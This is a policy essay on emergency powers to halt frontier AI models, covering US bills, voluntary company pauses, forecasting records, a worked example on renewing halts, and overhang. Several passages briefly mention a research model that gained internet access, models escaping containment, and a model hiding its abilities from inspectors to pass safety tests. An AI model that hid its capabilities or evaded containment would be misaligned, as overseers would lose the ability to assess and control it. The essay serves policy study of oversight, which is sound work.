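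The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic worries more about the government acting against Anthropic than about it failing to act against everyone. That would be understandable a few months after the June order, and a company that recently faced an arbitrary measure may notice real faults in a rival bill. Still, Anthropic drafted rules that would apply to itself. Hashim, who is critical of the draft overall, finds it better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on the risks of models that escape containment or automate AI research.

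### Approval before release

Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator did nothing, the model would stay unreleased, whereas under the other proposals a release goes ahead unless an official stops it. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already operates.

A licensing requirement is an ordinary rule, so it leaves officials with fewer reasons to use emergency powers, but it also makes false alarms harder to see. A company that receives a shutdown order can object to it. If a regulator leaves a licence application undecided for eight months, the effect may be the same, but the company has no decision it can easily challenge.

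The SAFE AI Act combines ordinary rules with an emergency power. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Jacobs describes a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or with customers. Models would have to meet government safety standards.

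The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's models improve or how much the developer puts into building them. The center could also require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues conclude would let it ban fully automated AI research. No other federal proposal in the table would limit the speed of progress directly, although a FRONTIER Act order could halt the training of a particular model.

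The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the embedded evaluators are among the delayed measures, the secretary could stop a model during that time without the people who were supposed to supply the evidence. Hashim and colleagues object to the delay because AI is advancing so quickly. The delay is just as worrying for anyone who fears an order based on weak evidence.

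California may act first. The state already has a frontier AI law, SB 53, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines a year after its passage. On 18 November 2026 the governor's office released recommendations that include baseline safety standards set by the state. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI commentary for company risk officers, groups these recommendations with the federal proposals that would allow emergency shutdowns. It argues that all of them assume somebody can recognise an imminent catastrophe, and asks who knows what evidence would count and whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedure.

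The last question is worth asking because a drill would cost little. In June, Anthropic discovered under pressure that it couldn't separate American users from foreign ones, so a partial restriction became a worldwide shutdown. A company that had rehearsed might have kept most of its service running. The recommendations are not law, but several leading developers are headquartered in California, so an order from the state could affect users everywhere.

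### A sunset clause for limits on state laws

The clearest sunset clause in any of the American proposals would have limited Congress's power over the states rather than the government's power over AI companies. On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the act as a single federal framework for governing AI. The act would have overridden state laws on the safety of frontier models for three years. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

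Companies that prefer one national rule would have had to win a new vote in Congress to keep the limit after that. The end date made sense because few legislators in 2026 could confidently say which AI rules would be appropriate in 2029.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of this draft, but its July text dropped the end date, so states could not have imposed new duties on developers to disclose risks, accept audits or report incidents until Congress changed the law. By December, Trahan had revised the Act, and none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare, including the revised version, would override stronger state laws. Obernolte was not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan was still talking to him.

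### Pauses that companies chose themselves

Two companies have also stopped some of their own work without being ordered to. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a pause in the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. When the company resumed, it kept frontier training off the live internet. On 18 August, according to Axios, OpenAI had already announced a two-week pause in some of its training.

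No such incident prompted Anthropic's delay. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what people intend). Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

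The training delay has an approximate end date, while the pause in releases ends on a condition that Anthropic will judge for itself. One of Clinton Rossiter's criteria for emergency government was that whoever holds a power should not decide when the emergency is over. At both companies, the same executives decided to stop and will decide, or have decided, when to restart. Because they have competitors, they lose something with each week of delay, which makes a pause more believable as a sign of real concern but also gives them a reason to end it early.

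Anthropic's delay may have little benefit. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Outsiders can see whether a model has been released, but confirming that training has stopped would require access to a company's computing records, so they mostly have to rely on the companies' statements. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Auditors with enough access could check whether training has stopped. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, inspectors would have such access but would be required to report only every six months. An eleven-day pause could begin and end between two reports, and inspectors would learn of it from the company's logs, if the company had kept them.

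## Which limits work when the emergency is an uncertain AI forecast

An official who halts an AI model before it has hurt anyone relies on a forecast. AI forecasts now have a track record, but it gives no simple reason to expect either false alarms or missed threats.

### The record so far

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions about test results, company revenue and mathematics, and found that most people had expected too little progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI had found to one such problem. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world politics) missed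 by the most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. Todd forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

Some of the most prominent public predictions have instead overestimated progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by September, and four of them had missed, including a claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a tiny sample, but a minister is likely to hear the prominent ones. More careful people can also expect too much. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that by August 2025 models might complete eight-hour programming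 tasks half the time. Progress sped up that year, but not nearly that much. Forecasters are sometimes right, too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%.

Forecasts can also change faster than a government would renew an emergency order. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved the likely date for automating software engineering at AI companies from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by the same three forecasters from the AI Futures Project, reported that their dates had hardly changed. Eighty-six days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates sharply forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now think that, unless somebody deliberately slows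 the work, some company will probably have AI systems in 2027 that it would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

The forecasters' main new evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, and would not have been surprised if the total rate were between 1.3 and 3 times the old one. In August, the forecasters' most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up of the size they now infer at less than 4%. They conclude that a pause is urgent. A government that had issued a 90-day order in August based on their earlier forecasts would have had to decide in November whether to renew it based on very different ones.

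The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives dates that are decades later. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked a panel when most panelists would agree that a commercial AI system could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

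Question wording can't explain most of this gap, because the AI Futures Project's milestone, beating top experts, is if anything harder to reach. Some of the gap may come from timing, since the survey closed six months before the November update. The panel's short-range forecasts already looked cautious. It expected AI to complete programming tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success by the end of the year, and METR published a result of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

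All these forecasts concern what AI can do or how much money it makes, whereas an emergency order would rest on a forecast of catastrophe. Skill at forecasting capabilities or revenue may not carry over to forecasting catastrophe. According to Todd, most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or GDP by now, even though they underestimated the technology.

Forecasts of harm are also harder to score. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower AI development. A commentary with the same title (Downes, 2026) quotes Amodei's worry that in 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". That puts the forecast between March and September 2027, but it describes a capability, which could exist without an attack. If companies slow down and no such attack happens, Amodei and his critics could both claim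 to have been right.

Most checks on emergency power guard against leaders who exaggerate a danger, but checks on measures justified by an AI forecast also have to work when experts underestimate the danger.

### A 90-day halt on a 20% chance

Suppose a government halts an AI model for 90 days because its experts see a 20% chance that running the model would cause a disaster. (The numbers are invented.) The halt works perfectly, and by day 90 nothing bad has happened.

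A quiet period while the model is switched off gives the government no evidence about whether the model is dangerous. Even a dangerous model does no harm when it is off, so the chance of danger is still 20%. If the model had kept running, and a dangerous model had an even chance of doing visible harm within 90 days, a quiet 90 days would have lowered the estimate to about 11%.

Suppose that continuing the halt costs 10 units and prevents a loss of 100 if the model is dangerous. Under the cost rule applied to the Guadeloupe evacuation, renewal is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 10%, so at 20% the government should renew. The next 90 days will be just as quiet, so it should renew again, and the order will last as long as one with no end date.

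A test can change this. Suppose inspectors have one that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Of 100 models like this one, 20 are dangerous, and the test flags 16 of them. It also flags 8 of the 80 safe ones. Two thirds of the flagged models are therefore dangerous, so a flag raises the chance from 20% to about 67%. A pass lowers it to about 5%:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.9} \approx 0.053$$

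The government should renew the halt if the test flags the model and lift it if the model passes. Always renewing would cause a loss of 10 units each time, and lifting the halt without a test would cause an average loss of 20. Following the test results in an average loss of 6.4, of which 2.4 comes from continued halts and 4 from dangerous models that pass.

An end date is useful only if officials must run a test before it arrives, and even then, changing one number can make passing the test worthless.

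| | Chance of danger after a pass | Renewal worthwhile above | Does a pass end the halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 5.3% | 10% | Yes |
| Test catches 50% of dangerous models, not 80% | 12.2% | 10% | No |
| Experts start at 35%, not 20% | 10.7% | 10% | No |
| Disaster costs 200 units, not 100 | 5.3% | 5% | No |

The catch rate is the most worrying of these numbers, because a model that hides its abilities from inspectors would lower it without anybody noticing. A second, equally good test with unrelated weaknesses would bring the chance of danger below the renewal threshold in all three failed cases. Repeating the same test might not, since a model that fooled it once could fool it again. If the possible loss is 10,000 units, the model would need four independent passes. A statute should therefore specify which results will end a halt before the tests are run. Otherwise, officials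 who want to continue the halt can require more passes by claiming a larger possible loss.

People also disagree about how much harm a halt would do. Amodei, who wants slower progress, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. *Full speed ahead* criticises a recent paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom leans towards building superintelligence quickly for the sake of people now alive. If delayed medicines and other losses raise the harm from a 90-day halt from 10 units to 25, the halt was not worth ordering on a 20% chance, though it would still be worth continuing after a flag.

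### Time limits and triggers for AI orders

No legislature has yet applied these checks to an AI halt, so the assessments below are inferences from the worked example and from how each check performed elsewhere.

A time limit is easy to write and requires no technical knowledge to enforce. Its length should depend on how long it takes to test the model. If a thorough test takes six weeks, officials with a 30-day order would have to renew it before they had the results, while a one-year order could keep a safe model switched off for more than ten months after it passed the test. The 45-day and 90-day orders in the July text of the FRONTIER Act look reasonable by this standard. But the new finding the bill requires for each renewal would mean little without a new test.

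A statute also has to specify what happens if the end date arrives without a test result. In the example, letting the halt lapse without a result does twice as much harm as renewing it without one. But if the halt continued automatically, officials who favored it would have no reason to test. The statute could instead end the halt if the government failed to run the test, and continue it if the company had refused access.

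Measures need different limits when imposing them or letting them lapse could have irreversible effects. A company can restart a halted service at any time, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. A ban on publication that lapses for even one afternoon may therefore be useless afterwards, so it should end only when somebody decides to end it. Destroying a model is also irreversible, so a government should need a judge's approval before ordering it.

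The trigger matters more for AI than for most emergencies, because experts disagree so widely about when the danger will come. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends thresholds set in advance, with developers committing to specific safety measures if a model crosses a stated level of dangerous ability. China's national emergency plan already lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In a voluntary framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the company Concordia AI, "yellow lines" call for extra protection, while crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on a model's development or release. Under Europe's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, developers are expected to define at least one tier of ability that no current model has reached, and to estimate when they might pass the highest tier.

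With a threshold like this, officials only have to establish what the model in front of them can do, not whether dangerous AI will arrive in 2027 or 2050. Legislators will also find it harder to target a company they dislike if they set the threshold before they know whose model will cross it first.

But a legal threshold tied to a particular test could become meaningless within a year. FrontierMath scores, for example, rose from about 40% to 94% in nine months. Broader wording lasts longer but is easier to apply too widely. One of the Shanghai framework's red lines is "lowering barriers" to acquiring harmful biological agents, a description that also fits a good textbook. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that rights suffer more where emergencies are easier to declare, which suggests that vague wording puts rights at risk, though orders to a single company may work differently.

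Legislators also have to set the trigger early because an AI incident may leave little time to act. California requires developers to report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and Europe's code allows two days for the worst disruptions to infrastructure. A column in The Progressive argues that the government needs legal authority in advance, so that it can shut a system down at once and "not after weeks of congressional debate". The need for speed justifies granting that authority in advance, but it doesn't extend to renewal, because officials who had to act within a day still have time to explain their decision within a month.

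### Votes and sunset clauses

A renewal vote suits a restriction on the whole industry, such as a cap on the computing power any developer may use to train a model, because legislators can decide whether the country should accept slower progress for another six months. It is much less suitable for an order against one model. Legislators can't debate a company's confidential test results in public, and few of them could evaluate the results in private.

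In El Salvador, the people whom the emergency harmed had few representatives. A halted AI company would have investors, lobbyists and millions of customers, so legislators would probably be more likely to end an AI restriction too early than to renew it indefinitely. A company in conflict with the governing party could be an exception. Bruce Ackerman's proposal to require a larger majority for each renewal would make an early end even more likely.

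A sunset clause could be more useful for AI than it has been for surveillance, because some AI forecasts have dates. By January 2028 it should be clear whether AI systems that do research better than the best humans arrived in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects. If Congress passed a law in early 2027 that expired in mid-2028, legislators would know the answer when they voted on renewal, whereas an October 2027 expiry would make them vote just before finding out.

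The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. If the law slowed development, a missed forecast date would be weak evidence that the forecasters were wrong. The executive should therefore report other evidence, such as how quickly models were improving before the law took effect and which dangerous abilities inspectors have found since.

### Reviewers and courts

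Reviewers of surveillance need access to government secrets, but companies hold most of the evidence about AI. Outsiders already rely heavily on the few organisations that study these companies closely. METR's estimate of one company's progress helped move several forecasters' dates by a year or more, although the estimate had a wide range.

Amodei's November proposals would require AI companies to give independent evaluators "roughly employee-like access". Lifland (2026) quotes this passage and supports the idea in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had criticised Amodei's earlier proposals for comparing voluntary monitoring with bank regulation, arguing that bank regulators have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. This objection is convincing where access depends on the company's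 consent, which the company could withdraw after a bad finding, but weaker where a statute guarantees access and lets officials halt the model.

If a halt should end only after a test, the reviewer who runs the test becomes the most important check. Without the reviewer, legislators would lack the information they need to vote, and judges would have only the two sides' claims. This reviewer needs access and secure tenure, as any reviewer does, but also funding that neither the company nor the official who ordered the halt controls. Before the test, the reviewer should publish the official estimate of the danger and the evidence that would change it.

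Judges are too slow, and know too little about AI, to decide for themselves whether a model is dangerous, but they can decide fairly quickly whether officials ran the required test and acted on the result. If the government halts one company's model but not a rival's equally capable one, judges also need no technical training to ask why, just as British judges asked why only foreign suspects were in detention.

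A judge who must find that the model is *probably* dangerous before approving a halt would refuse at a 20% chance of danger and approve at 67%, so officials would have to run the test before they could stop the model. A judge who must find only a *serious risk* of danger might approve at 20%. The serious-risk standard seems better for a first short order, and the stricter standard for a renewal.

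Amodei wants a defined administrative process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" about blocking models. Lifland agrees that the government should have the power to block them, but doubts that anyone can avoid contested decisions, given how little is known about assessing these risks. If Lifland is right, a good procedure can't ensure that every decision is correct, but it can keep a mistaken halt short and leave a record of the reasons for it.

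### Rivals abroad

A halt in one country does not stop developers in another. *AI pause will likely backfire* warns that a pause would push research underground and into countries with looser rules. Anthropic has made a similar point about companies. In a passage that Downes quotes, it said that a pause by one laboratory alone "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

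In the worked example, if there is an even chance that a rival will release an equally dangerous model anyway, the halt prevents an average of 50 units of loss instead of 100. The break-even chance then rises from 10% to 20%, which is what the experts estimated, so the halt would only break even. Officials and companies can make this argument against almost any restriction, so a reviewer should examine the claim about the rival as carefully as the claim about the model. A rival that is two years behind weakens the case for a 90-day halt much less than one that is two months behind.

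The problem is harder for longer restrictions. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and therefore probably needs an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese, European and American rules increasingly name the same dangers, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. That could help governments agree on a common trigger, but they would still be far from agreeing to stop.

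An international limit would also change how a sunset clause should work. If one country's law lapsed because its legislature was deadlocked, other countries might treat this as a breach and resume AI development. The countries would need matching expiry dates, or a rule requiring several months' notice before any law lapsed.

### A restriction that ends at the worst moment

An important objection to temporary AI restrictions is that some policies may have to last a long time to do any good, and ending them early could do great harm. *Cruxes for overhang*, from the research group AI Impacts, supports this objection. It lists ways a ceiling on the computing power used for training might suddenly disappear, including the government failing to renew it when it expires. The expiry date might fall during a budget fight or just after a foreign breakthrough, and every developer would then rush to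 use its new freedom.

The worked example supports this objection, since a blind lapse was worse than a blind renewal. AI Impacts suggests auditing training runs for safety, or raising the ceiling gradually. A statute could combine the two. The ceiling might double every six months if nobody acted, and rise faster if models passed their tests. A missed vote would then allow only a limited increase in computing power. The weakness of this design is that the ceiling will keep rising even if nobody works out how to make larger models safe.

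### Computing power that builds up during a halt

Another objection is that progress would jump suddenly when a halt ends, which may be more dangerous than steady progress. Chips keep improving during the halt, so developers can train much larger models once it is over. Researchers call this unused potential an overhang. A comment on *Against argument from overhang risk* gives the example of a three-year pause in which chipmakers release three generations of chips, each four times as good as the last. A billion dollars would then buy 64 times as much computing power as before the pause.

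How much of this potential developers could use is uncertain. After a pause, they might catch up to where they would have been or just resume at the old speed, and AI Impacts thinks the result would be somewhere in between. Developers learn from each large training run how to do the next one, and a pause deprives them of that experience. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for cases in which progress jumped after an interruption and found none. A later discussion, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, allows partial exceptions for land speed records and perhaps the American navy between the world wars. The lack of precedents is mildly reassuring, though few technologies depend on computing power as directly as AI does.

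*Against “argument from overhang risk”* distinguishes the claim that a pause does harm on balance from the claim that it helps less than people hope. An overhang can easily make a pause less useful, but it makes the pause harmful only if the jump in AI capabilities afterwards outweighs everything people learned in the meantime.

The size of the jump also depends on how long the halt lasts. At the rate in the three-year example, 90 days of better chips would give developers about 1.4 times as much computing power for the same money, compared with 64 times after three years. The overhang is therefore mainly an argument against long halts that end suddenly, and a short order against one model would create very little of it.

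*AI pause will likely backfire* adds that a pause would damage safety research, because researchers could experiment only on older, weaker models. This is a good argument against banning all work with a new model. Such a ban would also prevent the test that could end the halt. But a government can stop a company from releasing a model, or from using it to build the next one, and still let safety researchers study it under secure conditions.

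The activity an order stops can matter more than how long the order lasts. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve future models. Lifland estimates that this rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. That compares with two or three days for Anthropic's training delay. These figures are medians from very uncertain forecasting models, but such large differences suggest that legislators should decide which activity is dangerous before they debate how long an order should last.

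### A danger that never ends

Temporary powers may also be unsuited to a permanent danger. Bostrom (2019) argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that humanity may one day invent a technology that lets almost anyone cause mass destruction. Governments could delay such inventions, and Bostrom thinks it can help to "buy a little time", but delay is no solution if the danger lasts. The general solution would need police able to stop nearly every attempt in advance and global governance strong enough to settle the most serious conflicts between states. As an example of intensive surveillance, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which he calculates would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world GDP in total.

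Bostrom deliberately leaves out most of the arguments against such a system. *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom* quotes his conclusion that the argument gives a "pro tanto reason" for stronger policing and global governance, meaning a reason that other considerations might outweigh. Luke Kemp raises one such consideration in an article summarised in CSER's *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021). He argues that politicians have tended to reach for more power during crises, and that citizens of democracies should be wary. CSER studies risks to humanity's survival, so this warning comes from someone who thinks such risks are real.

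A lasting danger does need lasting law, but that is mainly a reason for permanent ordinary rules on testing, licensing and incident reports, with a narrow emergency power for cases those rules do not cover. The statute granting that power can be permanent, with a short time limit on every order made under it. If legislators need time to write the ordinary rules, they can create a temporary emergency power that expires late enough for them to finish.

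The need for permanent surveillance of the kind Bostrom describes would be much harder to verify than the need for a halt on an AI model. Inspectors can test a halted model, but nobody can test a whole population to find out who would have built a weapon if unwatched. An absence of attacks could mean that the surveillance had prevented them or that nobody had planned any. A legislature that reviewed the system every year could therefore keep renewing it without ever learning whether it was needed.
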